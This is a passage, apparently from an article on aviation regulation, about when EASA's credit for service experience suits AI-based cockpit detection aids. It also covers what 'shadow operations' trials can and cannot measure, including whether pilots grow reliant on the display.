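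The credit therefore makes most sense for a Level 1 aid that pilots can ignore, used alongside equipment that works without it. It makes much less sense for a system that replaces the pilot or an existing safeguard, because that system's failures would add directly to the risk.

EASA would also let companies collect service experience in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. These trials could provide many more independent encounters than a test team could stage. But if the crew can't see the detector's output, the trial measures only its misses and false alarms. To find out whether pilots look outside less when they have the display, researchers would have to track their eyes on flights with it on and flights with it off.
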